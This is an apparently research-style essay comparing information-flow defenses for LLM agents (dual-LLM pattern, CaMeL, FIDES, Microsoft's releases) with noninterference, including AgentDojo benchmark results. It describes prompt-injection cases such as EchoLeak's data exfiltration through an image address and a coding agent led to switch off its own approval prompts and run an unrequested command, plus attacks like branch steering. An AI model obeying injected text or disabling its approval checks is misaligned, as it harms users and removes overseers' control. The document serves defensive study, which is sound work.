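# Where information-flow defenses for LLM agents relax noninterference, and whether this repeats the history of trusted downgraders

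## What noninterference would demand of an agent

Information-flow control is a branch of computer security that marks data by where it came from and who may read it, then limits what the data may affect. Researchers now apply it to LLM agents, programs in which a large language model (LLM) decides what actions to take on a user's behalf. Agents read text written by strangers, who can hide instructions in it. The strictest protection, noninterference, would keep such text from having any effect on the actions worth protecting. But many ordinary errands depend on what strangers write, so the published designs each let some of that influence through. Designers of earlier secure systems met a similar problem and allowed a few privileged programs, called trusted downgraders, to break the flow rules. Whether the agent designs repeat that history depends on what they let through that noninterference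 would forbid.

### Agents and injected instructions

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Microsoft's FIDES system, describes the loop in which an agent usually runs. An application sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, such as functions that read email or send a message. The model answers with either text for the user or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. The application makes the call, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model produces a final response. The model can't call the tools itself, so the application can refuse any call it requests.

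Tool results enter the same conversation as the user's request, so the model's next output depends on both. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a design for agents that keep state across queries, traces prompt injection to this shared channel, where instructions and data both arrive as natural language. A direct injection places malicious instructions in the input submitted to the model, while an indirect injection places them in content the agent reads later, such as an email, a web page or a file. Information-flow defenses mostly address indirect injection, because in that case the user is honest and the malicious text comes from someone else.

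Such attacks have reached deployed products, and *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) describes two of them. In EchoLeak, an email broke confidentiality by causing Microsoft 365 Copilot to send the user's data to an unauthorized recipient inside the address of an image. In CVE-2025-53773, an untrusted comment in a source file broke integrity by causing GitHub Copilot's agent mode to switch off its own approval prompts and run a command that the user never requested.

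### Labels and how they combine

A label records these two concerns on each piece of data. In the simplest scheme, which Costa and colleagues use as their starting point, integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and confidentiality is either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). These values are ordered T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H, where ⊑ means "may flow to". Trusted data may go anywhere untrusted data may go, and public data may go anywhere secret data may go, but not the reverse. Each pair of values forms a lattice, an ordered set with a rule for combining any two members. That rule, called the join and written ⊔, gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

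Suppose an agent looks up a customer in a company database, which yields trusted and secret data, (T, H). It then searches the public web, which yields untrusted and public data, (U, L). If it writes a paragraph from both, the paragraph's label is

(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H).

The paragraph is untrusted because a stranger may have shaped part of it, and secret because part of it came from the database. Richer lattices work the same way. For example, if a document's confidentiality label lists the people who may read it, the join of two labels keeps only the people on both lists.

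Nobody can reliably tell which part of a prompt produced which part of a model's answer, so Costa and colleagues give the answer the join of the labels of everything in the prompt. This is safe but imprecise, because once one untrusted email enters the conversation, every later tool call that the model requests also carries the label U. In *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of work on ordinary programs, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) call this "label creep" and blame it for making run-time labeling too restrictive for general use. The problem is especially severe for agents because a language model's answer can depend on everything in its prompt.

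### Noninterference as a comparison of two runs

Labels are bookkeeping. Noninterference is the property that the bookkeeping is supposed to secure, and its definition does not mention labels at all. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave it for a machine that several users share. Take any sequence of commands w, and write ⟦w⟧ᵤ for what user u sees after the machine has run it. Now delete from w every command that came from a group of users G, and call the shorter sequence p(w). The group G does not interfere with another group G′ if, for every w and every user u in G′,

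⟦w⟧ᵤ = ⟦p(w)⟧ᵤ.

Noninterference requires that what one group of users does has no effect on what another group can see. Later authors usually vary the inputs instead of deleting the first group's commands. In Sabelfeld and Myers's version, an attacker must see no difference between two executions that differ only in their confidential input.

For an agent, integrity noninterference compares two runs with the same user request and the same trusted data. Only the untrusted data differs: another set of emails, another web page. The protected actions must then be the same in both runs, down to their order and their arguments if the policy protects those too. The protected actions are the consequential ones, such as paying money or sending mail outside the company. If A(q, t, u) stands for the sequence of protected actions that follows from request q, trusted data t and untrusted data u, the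 condition is

A(q, t, u₁) = A(q, t, u₂) for all u₁ and u₂.

For secrets, noninterference likewise compares two runs that differ only in the user's secrets. Everything public, including whatever the attacker sends, is the same in both. The attacker must observe the same thing in each.

Neither condition requires the agent to do its job well. In an example from Dongol, an agent that pays both Bob and Mallory regardless of what the invoice contains passes the integrity test, because the invoice doesn't affect its actions. The agent has a bug, but an attacker gains no control through it.

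Language models complicate the comparison because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so almost every agent would fail a test that compared single runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which presents a small programming language for agents with machine-checked security proofs, compares probability distributions instead, requiring that the two inputs give an observer the same chances of seeing each result. The guarantee it proves is slightly weaker because, like most guarantees of this kind, it lets hidden inputs affect whether a program finishes. The paper also proves that the statistical distance between the two distributions is at most the average of the two runs' probabilities of not finishing. For a program that always finishes, the distance is zero and the guarantee is exact.

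### Why a meeting request breaks it

A user might tell an agent, "read my email and, if someone asks for a meeting, create the event." Costa and colleagues use a version of this task in which the agent checks the top three emails. In this example, all email is untrusted because anyone can send it, and creating a calendar event is a protected action.

Suppose an agent gets the same user request and the same trusted data in two runs, and only the mailbox differs. The first mailbox holds only newsletters. The second is the same except that one message asks for a meeting on Friday at 3pm with Alice and Charlie. Integrity noninterference requires the agent to take the same protected actions in both runs, but the task requires it to create an event only in the second. No agent can therefore complete the task correctly in both runs and satisfy noninterference.

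The argument holds for any model, however capable. It also holds without an attacker, since the message may come from an honest colleague. Randomizing the agent's behavior does not help either. If the agent creates the event with probability p for one mailbox, it must do so with probability p for the other, so its two success rates add up to at most 100%. The exception for programs that never finish allows an agent that creates the event when somebody asks and otherwise hangs forever, but that agent still fails the task, because the user with the newsletters is waiting for an answer.

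Strict label tracking preserves noninterference but prevents the agent from completing the task. Once the agent reads the mailbox, the conversation becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks the calendar call whether or not anyone asked for a meeting. The conflict goes away only if somebody trusts some of the senders, leaves the calendar unprotected, or lets the emails have a limited effect.

Other tasks conflict with noninterference in the same way. Dongol's agent pays the amount stated on an invoice, which an attacker may have written. Garby and colleagues imagine a user who wants to send a friend $50 using payment details from the friend's website. The confidentiality version of noninterference also fails on ordinary tasks. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, describes an assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's availability. If the assistant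 runs twice with the same email but different calendars, its replies differ. Noninterference rejects this disclosure even though the user wanted it.

### Which tasks depend on the data

Costa and colleagues turn this observation into a way of classifying tasks. A task t is a triple (q, T, D): the user's query q, a list of tools T (here a list, and no longer the label for trusted data), and a set D of possible starting states of the data, such as all the mailboxes the agent might find. For each state d in D, ⟦t⟧ d is the set of action sequences that would solve the task there. The subscript ¬Query strips out the queries to the model, so that only tool calls and the final response remain. The task is data-independent if

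⋂_{d ∈ D} (⟦t⟧ d)_{¬Query} ≠ ∅,

or, in words, if at least one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the data turns out to be. Otherwise the task is data-dependent. The meeting request is data-dependent, since every solution for one mailbox contains a calendar call and no solution for the other does.

"Send my top three emails to a colleague on Slack" is data-independent on this definition, though the message depends on the emails. The agent can write the same two calls for every mailbox because the second call can refer to the emails by a variable name, without the model seeing their text. The same holds if a quarantined LLM, a separate model with no tools, first summarizes the emails. Untrusted data therefore need not influence the choice of tools in a data-independent task. But the two-run test also fails here if the text of the Slack message is a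 protected output.

The definition also applies regardless of where the data comes from. A task whose steps depend only on the company's trusted database is data-dependent, but it poses no difficulty for integrity. The difficulty arises when the steps depend on untrusted data.

The share of tasks that are data-dependent varies with the kind of work. Costa and colleagues sorted the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack assignments. Data-dependent tasks made up 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks. Giving up these tasks might matter little for an office assistant, but it would make a banking assistant much less useful.

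### Explicit and implicit flows

Untrusted text in the meeting request affects the agent's actions in two ways. The agent copies the date, time and guest list from the email into the new event. This is an explicit flow, in which a value travels by copying or computing. Whether the agent creates an event at all also depends on the email. This is an implicit flow, in which a value has its effect through the path the program takes. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* illustrates the difference with two code fragments that go back to Dorothy Denning. The statement "leak = secret" copies the secret openly. A program that sets leak to 0 if the secret is even and to 1 if it is odd reveals the secret's last bit without copying the secret.

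Implicit flows are harder to control at run time because information also flows through the branch that the program does not take. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that if a secret causes a program to skip an assignment, no run-time check takes place, but an observer can still learn the secret from the unchanged variable. Similarly, a calendar that the agent leaves empty depends on the untrusted mailbox as much as a full one does, even though the agent made no call for a monitor to inspect.

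FIDES deliberately leaves implicit flows open. For secrets, Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, a weaker property that compares the effects of a given execution path on different data and ignores what an observer learns from the choice of path. They argue that full noninterference would amount to banning every tool that may write public data once the agent has called a tool that may read secrets. This fairly describes how strict enforcement would affect a typical assistant, which reads private data early and acts in public later.

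### Endorsement and declassification

A system can also keep tracking a flow and make an explicit exception for it. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) calls noninterference too restrictive for most real systems and uses "downgrading" for the deliberate exceptions. Endorsement raises integrity by relabeling untrusted data as trusted. Declassification lowers confidentiality by relabeling secret data so that more people may read it. Endorsing the paragraph labeled (U, H) above produces (T, H), and declassifying it produces (U, L). In the meeting example, a designer might endorse only the fact that somebody asked for a meeting, so that the calendar call can go ahead. The assistant that replies with the user's availability needs declassification because it sends out private calendar data.

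The two operations weaken different guarantees. The language of Garby and colleagues has an endorsement command that changes only the integrity part of a label, and they prove that no use of it can leak secrets, whatever the untrusted input. Integrity has no such protection, because the command exists to weaken it. Cecchetti and colleagues write that a system loses noninterference once it permits downgrading, and that the open problem is which weaker guarantee can replace it. Exceptions are also more laborious to write for agents. A programmer can mark each exception in the fixed text of a conventional program, but, as Dongol notes, a model chooses an agent's behavior afresh for every task, so somebody would have to write the endorsements and release policies for each task.

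### What untrusted data can affect

An exception can let untrusted data affect an agent's control flow, tool choice or outputs. Control flow covers which branch the agent follows, whether it repeats a step and when it stops. An email might change tool choice by leading the planner (the model that chooses tool calls) to forward a message instead of creating an event. Outputs include the date in the calendar entry and the summary that the user reads. *SPA* counts the choice and order of tools as control flow and treats only the values passed to tools as separate. The three-way division is useful because a design can fix the permitted tools before the agent reads any email and still let an email's content determine which of them run.

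## How the dual-LLM pattern, CaMeL and FIDES separate trusted from untrusted data

A planner that never reads an email can't follow instructions hidden in it. The dual-LLM pattern, CaMeL and FIDES all build on this idea. In each, a second model with no tools reads the untrusted text, and the planner can refer to that text by name without reading it. They differ in when the planner chooses its tool calls and in what the surrounding software checks before running them.

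### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison (2023) proposed the dual-LLM pattern in an April blog post, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, without an implementation. The planner, which Willison calls the privileged LLM, takes input from trusted sources, mainly the user, and can request tool calls. The quarantined LLM reads untrusted content and has no tools, because Willison expects that an injected instruction could take it over at any time. The controller is ordinary software that sits between the two models. It interacts with the user, runs both models, carries out the planner's tool calls and stores the results.

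In Willison's example, the planner directs the summarizing of a user's latest email without receiving the text of the email or the summary. It instructs the controller to fetch the email and assign the result to a variable, $VAR1. The controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name. The planner then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the text into a prompt, runs the quarantined LLM and stores the output as $VAR2, reporting to the planner only that the summary is ready. The planner then instructs the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the user the summary.

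Free text from the quarantined LLM must never reach the planner, since an injected instruction can survive a summary. Willison makes one exception, for answers that the controller can check against a fixed set of categories. The pattern has no labels or policies, so its protection depends entirely on keeping the two models apart. Willison warns that if a programming mistake lets untrusted text through to the planner, the effort of separating them is wasted. He calls the solution "pretty bad" because it is complex to build and awkward to use.

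When a user gives such an assistant the meeting request, the planner has the controller fetch the top three emails, then has the quarantined LLM decide whether any sender is asking for a meeting. The answer is stored in a variable that the planner can't read, so the planner can't use it to choose between creating an event and stopping. Under the category exception, the controller confirms that the answer is a plain yes or no and passes it to the planner. If it is yes, the planner has the quarantined LLM extract the date, time and guests into another variable and passes that variable to the calendar.

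The pattern therefore keeps the emails' wording away from the planner, but the emails can still influence the agent's actions in two ways. A yes-or-no answer derived from them determines whether the calendar call happens, and text derived from them fills in the event unchecked.

In the dual-LLM pattern, untrusted data can still supply false values, and a false recipient can do much more harm than a false date in a calendar. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reports this objection from the Google DeepMind team that built CaMeL. In the team's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. But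 the quarantined LLM takes the address from the notes, so someone who can write in them can have the document sent to the wrong person without changing any of these steps.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning) keeps the two models and adds a written plan and a check on data. According to Willison, the planner turns the user's request into a complete program in a restricted version of Python. CaMeL uses Python because language models already write it well.

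The planner writes this program before any tool has run, using only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. The code must handle results the planner will never see, so the descriptions have to state the exact format of what each tool returns. AgentDojo's standard descriptions don't, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add this information before CaMeL agents could complete a reasonable share of tasks. The programs are fairly short. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), who adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, found that CaMeL's AgentDojo plans averaged about 52 lines, with about five tool calls and four conditional branches.

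A custom interpreter then executes the program. It treats the quarantined LLM as a function that takes text and returns a value of a stated type, such as an email address. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends CaMeL with checks on the plan before it runs, describes two tags that the interpreter attaches to each value. Sources records where the value came from, and Readers records who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values each one was derived from, so an address extracted from an email keeps the email as a source. The planner sees none of these values. Its work ends once it has written the program, unless the run fails and a retry loop around the interpreter starts another attempt.

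Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, the policy receives the requested call, its arguments and their tags, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason. Willison illustrates this with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The policies always let the agent read the email, but let it send one only to a trusted recipient. Bob's address is suspect because it came from an email. If it matches an address the user has already marked as trusted, the message is sent; otherwise the system can ask the user to approve it.

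CaMeL thus checks the flow that the dual-LLM pattern leaves unchecked. Its effectiveness depends on the policies, which someone has to write and maintain. Nikolaou and colleagues add that each policy applies to a single call when it happens, so it can't naturally express a rule about the whole run, such as a requirement that the agent eventually close every incident ticket it opens.

For the meeting request, a simplified CaMeL plan might look like this:

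```
emails = read_emails(3)
wanted = query_quarantined_llm("Does any email ask for a meeting?", emails, bool)
if wanted:
    event = query_quarantined_llm("Extract the event details", emails, Event)
    set_event(event)
```

The planner writes these lines without reading any emails, and nothing in the mailbox can add another line. But the emails still determine whether the last two lines run and what the event contains.

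The policy for set_event determines whether the calendar call goes through. The interpreter can take into account the condition that led to the call as well as its arguments. In a confidentiality example from Garby and colleagues, a plan sends an email only if a secret account balance is above a threshold, and CaMeL refuses the call because the condition depends on the secret. A calendar policy that was equally strict about untrusted data would refuse every event the meeting task calls for. For the task to succeed, the policy has to accept strangers' emails as a source for both the decision to call set_event and the event's details.

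### Control-flow integrity

CaMeL's fixed program secures control-flow integrity. The term comes from systems security, where it means that a running program can follow only the paths a policy specifies. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapt it to agents. They define a control-flow plan as a program, specified in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order as a function of tool results and intermediate computations. An agent has control-flow integrity if its execution stays within a control-flow plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

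The definition can be compared with the two-run test for noninterference. Let C(q, t, u) be the sequence of tools that an agent calls given request q, trusted data t and untrusted data u. Control-flow integrity requires a plan P, fixed by q and t alone, such that

C(q, t, u) = run(P(q, t), u) for all u.

Here u can affect the run but not the plan. Noninterference would also keep u from affecting the protected calls. An agent that runs the meeting plan above has control-flow integrity because it follows the same plan for every mailbox, but it does not satisfy noninterference.

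Peters-Gill and colleagues openly accept the weakness that untrusted data may select among the branches of the plan, though it can't introduce a new one. They call this selection "branch steering", a term from Foerster and colleagues, and note that the probabilistic noninterference of Garby and colleagues would forbid it.

The definition of control-flow integrity is also weaker than noninterference because it restricts only which tools run and in what order, not their arguments. An assistant can satisfy it and still send Bob's document to a stranger's address. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore define a stronger property, "CaMeL-secure", which adds a policy enforced on every tool call. If the policy is empty, this property reduces to control-flow integrity.

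The definition also doesn't limit how much a plan may permit. A plan could have one branch for every available tool and use the content of an email to select the branch. This plan would meet the definition, but the email's sender could choose the tool. The guarantee is therefore weaker when the plan permits more, and how much it permits depends on the planner. The guarantee may be enough when the user's request is specific, since a sensible plan for the meeting task contains no call that deletes files. A vague request, such as "deal with my inbox", is more likely to produce a plan with many branches.

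Conversely, noninterference implies control-flow integrity for a deterministic agent whose tool calls are all protected. If no call depends on untrusted data, trusted input alone determines the plan the calls follow.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES calls its planner after each tool result to get the next action, instead of following a plan made in advance. The planner can therefore respond to trusted results as they arrive, whereas CaMeL's planner has to anticipate them. Foerster and colleagues compare FIDES's approach to writing CaMeL's program one line at a time.

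User and system messages normally enter the conversation as trusted and public. Tool results come with their own labels, which may apply to a whole result or to single fields, so one email can combine a trusted timestamp with an untrusted body. FIDES keeps a running label for the planner's conversation and shows the planner any part of a new result that would leave that label unchanged. It stores every other part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, such as #read_emails_0. Costa and colleagues call this selective hiding. It keeps the conversation as free of taint as hiding every result would, but lets the planner read the parts that add no taint.

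When the planner passes a variable as an argument to a tool, FIDES replaces it with the stored contents just before the call and keeps their labels. Each call thus has one label for the decision to make it and another for each argument. For a tool that sends messages, a designer could require the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted, but let the message text draw on an untrusted web page.

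The planner has two further tools for working with hidden data:

- query_llm sends a question and chosen variables to the quarantined LLM. The planner can restrict the answer to a type, such as a Boolean (true or false) or a choice from a list, and the decoding software then prevents the model from producing anything else. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label combines those of the conversation and of every variable in the query. It can also record the type.
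- inspect shows the planner what a variable contains and raises the conversation's label to match.

Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first covers consequential actions. Let ℓ_f be the label on the decision to call tool f, and let ℓ₁ to ℓₙ be the labels on its arguments. The call may proceed only if

ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = (T, _),

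where the blank allows any level of confidentiality. In other words, the decision and every argument must be trusted.

The other policy covers confidentiality. Suppose a call sends an argument to a set of people R, such as the recipients of an email, and the argument's label allows a set of people S to read it. The call may proceed only if R ⊆ S, meaning that every recipient is allowed to read the argument.

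With only the confidentiality policy, an injected instruction could still cause the agent to send a message, but the message could reveal only what its recipients were already allowed to read. The consequential-action policy alone would let secrets leave the system, but only in a tool call that trusted data led to. Costa and colleagues assume such a release is intentional and compare the rule to robust declassification, an older principle that limits an attacker's control over what a system reveals. A designer can apply both policies to a tool that sends information out. By default, neither policy covers the final reply to the user, which Costa and colleagues treat as inconsequential.

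In Costa and colleagues' example, the planner handles the meeting request in five calls. It first fetches the emails, and FIDES hides their text from it. It then uses query_llm to check whether any of them contains a meeting request, allowing only a Boolean answer, and reads that answer with inspect. If the answer is yes, it uses query_llm again to extract the event's details into a variable, which it passes to set_event.

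This sequence breaks the consequential-action policy twice. The decision to create the event depends on an inspected Boolean from untrusted emails, and the event's details come from the same emails, so neither the decision nor the argument is trusted. For the decision, Costa and colleagues suggest a looser policy that accepts an untrusted Boolean, since a single Boolean is unlikely to carry an injected instruction. A designer would also have to let set_event accept untrusted details. In both cases, the exception is in the policy, and FIDES still labels the value as untrusted.

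In both CaMeL and FIDES, a single yes-or-no answer from a stranger's email can determine whether the event is created. CaMeL writes the code for both answers before the agent reads the email, so a person or a checking program can examine it. The FIDES planner chooses its next step after it receives the answer, which makes FIDES more adaptable but leaves no finished plan to inspect. If a policy blocks a tool call, FIDES also reports the refusal to the planner, which can then try something else.

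### Microsoft's releases in 2026

In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Developers mark which tools cannot run once the agent has read untrusted data, and set the highest confidentiality level of the data each tool may send out. The framework hides untrusted results by default. It can block a call that breaks a policy or ask the user to approve it.

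Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates the system on an assistant that sorts bug reports, with hiding switched off so the planner reads untrusted reports directly. The planner may follow an instruction in a report to open a file of secrets. The framework allows that call but marks the conversation private, then blocks the agent from posting a public comment. It also blocks the agent from writing to a file while untrusted text is in the conversation. With hiding off, untrusted text can still steer the agent's use of tools that no policy protects, so the guarantee depends on developers protecting the right tools.

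It also depends on labels, and Microsoft's pages give different defaults for when a developer forgets to add one. According to the May post, the framework treats an unlabeled tool as trusted and public. The product documentation lists the default for unlabeled tool output as untrusted and public, which is much safer for integrity. According to the documentation, the feature works only in Python so far.

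Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, published in June 2026, extends the approach to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a terminal. Support is experimental and off by default. The assistant keeps one label for the whole conversation, updates it after each tool result and checks it before certain calls. The labels come from GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. It marks files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. Microsoft has also released an open-source gateway that can add labels for servers that don't supply them.

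The policies in the June article are looser than the two in the research paper. One stops the coding assistant from posting publicly after it has read both untrusted and private data. An assistant that has read only public repositories may still post without approval, even though strangers wrote some of what it read. A sample policy for Microsoft Teams allows any message that the agent composes in a trusted context. In an untrusted context, the agent may send the message if every member of the channel is already allowed to read the content, and otherwise must ask the user. Both policies mainly prevent leaks. They let untrusted text cause an agent to send a message, which integrity noninterference would forbid if sending messages were a protected action. This is reasonable for an assistant that answers strangers' bug reports, but it gives up some of the protection against injected instructions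 that the consequential-action policy would provide.

The table lists the main relaxations in the three research designs, with Microsoft's products included where they add one.

| Relaxation | Dual-LLM pattern | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted values in tool arguments and in what the user reads | Yes, unchecked | Yes; policies check arguments | Yes; policies check arguments |
| Short untrusted answers shown to the planner | Yes, from fixed categories | No | Yes, if the policy accepts them |
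| Untrusted data choosing among prewritten branches | No prewritten plan | Yes | No prewritten plan |
| Another attempt after a failed or refused call | Not specified | Yes, through a retry loop | Yes, the planner learns of the refusal |
| Human judgment about which data to trust | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User approval of a call that breaks a policy | Not part of the pattern | Yes | Optional in Microsoft's products |

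## What strict enforcement costs in completed tasks

Designers relax their policies because strict ones stop agents from finishing ordinary work. Several teams have measured the drop in completed tasks on AgentDojo, which tests whether an agent completes the user's task and whether an injected attack succeeds.

### FIDES with its policies off and on

Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 97 user tasks five times each with GPT-4o, and again with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. They compared FIDES with a basic planner that puts every tool result straight into the conversation. With policy checks off, the basic planner is an ordinary unprotected agent. With checks on, it loses access to most of the protected tools as soon as it reads untrusted data.

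The policies in these tests were looser than the consequential-action policy that the paper defines. They required the decision to call a tool to be trusted but did not restrict the labels on its arguments. They also let an agent send a message from an untrusted conversation if every recipient had permission to read the content. Noninterference would forbid both exceptions, so the tests understate how many tasks it would prevent agents from completing. However, the tested version of FIDES also left out typed answers, such as the inspected Boolean in the meeting example, which might have allowed agents to complete some data-dependent tasks.

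The table gives the percentage of tasks that each planner completed without an attack, first with checks off and then with checks on.

| Suite | Data-dependent tasks | Basic, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | Basic, o1 | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0 | 75.0 → 37.0 | 63.5 → 59.0 | 70.0 → 48.0 | 77.5 → 64.5 |
| Travel | 10.0 | 70.0 → 73.0 | 50.0 → 41.0 | 82.0 → 75.0 | 75.0 → 68.0 |
| Banking | 43.8 | 98.8 → 37.5 | 65.0 → 52.5 | 96.2 → 37.5 | 78.8 → 56.2 |
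| Slack | 42.9 | 93.3 → 20.0 | 63.8 → 47.6 | 87.6 → 17.1 | 79.0 → 54.3 |

The basic planner lost more than half of its banking tasks and more than three quarters of its Slack tasks. FIDES lost fewer because it hides untrusted results from the planner. The basic planner lost few or no travel tasks because many of them use tools that the policies allow in an untrusted conversation. The number of lost tasks therefore depends on which tools a policy protects as well as on the tasks themselves.

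To test security, Costa and colleagues paired each user task with every injection task in the same suite. They assumed the attacker knew which tools the agent had. With policy checks off and GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. In FIDES, hiding untrusted data stopped most of the attacks, and the policy checks stopped the rest.

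These counts exclude some cases that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks. In some of these cases, the policy had blocked the call. In others, it allowed the action, or the injection changed only the text of the agent's answer.

### Losses that better models reduce

A planner can fail under FIDES even when no policy blocks it, because it has to work with the names of variables instead of their contents. GPT-4o sometimes confused the names, and it used the quarantined LLM correctly on only some tasks. With the policy checks off, FIDES completed fewer tasks than the basic planner, by an average over the four suites of 23.7 percentage points with GPT-4o and 6.3 points with o1.

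Both of those models date from 2024. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reran FIDES on AgentDojo with newer ones, including GPT-5. They let agents continue past a policy violation and counted how many human approvals each successful run would have needed. If a human may approve any number of calls, the policies can't stop a task from being finished, so completion depends on the model's own skill. On that measure, FIDES completed 56.3% of tasks with GPT-4o, against 72.2% for the basic agent. With GPT-5, the handicap from hidden data disappeared, and FIDES completed 78.9%, against 72.3% for the basic agent.

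### Losses that come from the policies

FIDES with GPT-5 completed 57.1% of tasks without any approvals, 21.8 percentage points fewer than with them. For GPT-4o, the difference was 6 points. The original tests show the same pattern: switching on the checks lowered FIDES's task completion by an average of about 10.5 points with GPT-4o and 16.8 with o1. This is probably because a stronger model gets far enough to be blocked by the policy on tasks that a weaker model would have failed anyway. Better models complete more tasks overall, but policies cause a larger share of their failures.

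Costa and colleagues inspected the tasks that FIDES failed with GPT-4o and found that the policies had blocked most of them as intended. Many banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. The policy blocks the payment however capable the model is, because the payment depends on the untrusted file. Under enforcement, the basic planner scored 37.5% on banking tasks with both GPT-4o and o1.

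Some blocked calls are avoidable, though. The FIDES planner has no information about the policies, so it can taint the conversation unnecessarily. In one Slack task, it fetched the list of channels although the user had already named the right one. Kolluri and colleagues built a variant called Prudentia, which gives the planner information about labels and policies and has it justify reading hidden data. With GPT-5, Prudentia completed 72.7% of tasks without any approvals.

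That may be close to the limit. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of the 97 tasks as data-dependent, so an agent that completed every other task but none of these would score about 79%. This limit is approximate, since some data-dependent tasks rely on trusted data or end in calls that no policy protects.

Strict enforcement does not necessarily reduce the number of completed tasks when none of them are data-dependent. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browsing agents in which the user only wants to post a comment or upvote a post. Prudentia stopped every attack without needing approvals. With all four models tested, it also completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent, partly because injected instructions often distracted the unprotected agent.

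CaMeL also completes fewer tasks when its policies are on, even with recent models. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, ran it three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. It completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5 when policies were off, but only 18 with each model when they were on.

With only 16 distinct tasks, the 95% confidence intervals are wide: 43% to 90% and 49% to 92% with policies off, and 11% to 64% with policies on. They overlap, so the size of the loss is unclear from these runs. The difference is clearer in the runs under attack, which combine each task with up to nine injections. Completion there fell from 71.1% to 30% with GPT-5.2 and from 72.2% to 41.5% with MiMo-v2.5, and the intervals do not overlap. But those intervals treat every task-injection pair as a separate sample. Because all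 the pairs come from the same 16 tasks, the intervals are probably too narrow as a guide to other banking work.

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, found a similar loss in their system, TypeGuard, which is built quite differently. Its agent writes Haskell programs. A type checker examines each program before it runs, and an existing Haskell library tracks labels during the run. Unlike CaMeL's planner, a TypeGuard agent may read data and then write more code in response. On the 21 Slack tasks with GPT-5.4, turning on comparable policies cut completed tasks from 15 to 8 for TypeGuard and from 15 to 7 for CaMeL.

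Zhou and colleagues attribute these failures to the policies, writing that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit", such as forwarding the contents of an untrusted channel to another user. But that depends on the labels, since a secure policy could allow the same message if the designer trusted everyone who can post in the channel. Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, recovers some blocked tasks by endorsing untrusted data.

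In a later version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues renamed the system ELBA and tested four models. With the policies enforced, ELBA completed 8 to 10 Slack tasks, depending on the model, down from 14 to 18. CaMeL completed 4 to 6, down from 13 to 17. They attribute ELBA's lead to its ability to write new code after seeing data, which also makes it about three times as slow. ELBA still completed at least six fewer tasks with every model when the policies were enforced.

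### What AgentDojo cannot show

AgentDojo makes the benefit of enforcement hard to see because its attacks are fixed texts, whereas a real attacker can study a defense and target its gaps. In Garby and colleagues' tests of CaMeL with policies off, five of 622 completed runs under attack ended in a successful injection. On these figures alone, enforcing policies would seem to prevent very few injections while losing nearly half of the completed tasks.

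One reason is that many of the attacks don't test the policies. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 pairings of a banking task with an injection and found that in 97, the attack needs tool calls or file reads that a plan for the user's task would not normally contain. An agent that fixes its plan before reading untrusted data generally resists such attacks without any policy, so only the other 47 pairings test what the policies add.

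Zhou and colleagues' results show how much vulnerability tests with fixed attacks can miss. ELBA and CaMeL resisted every injection in AgentDojo's standard attacks, even with policies off. In a separate adversarial evaluation across four models, ELBA without policies resisted from 57.8% of injections (Claude Opus 4.7) to 84.5% (GPT-5.4). With policies on, it resisted all of them.

AgentDojo also supplies no labels, so each team must add its own. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's injection tasks targeted it. This gives a clear baseline, but it guarantees that the labels cover every place an attack comes from, and nobody deploying an agent has a list of those places. The fall from 152 injections to none therefore shows that the policies work when the labels are right, but not how often labels would be right in a real deployment.

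How finely data is labeled also affects task completion. One office task requires retrieving a password-reset link from the user's email, and the planner failed it because it couldn't distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. Finer labels might have let the planner complete it.

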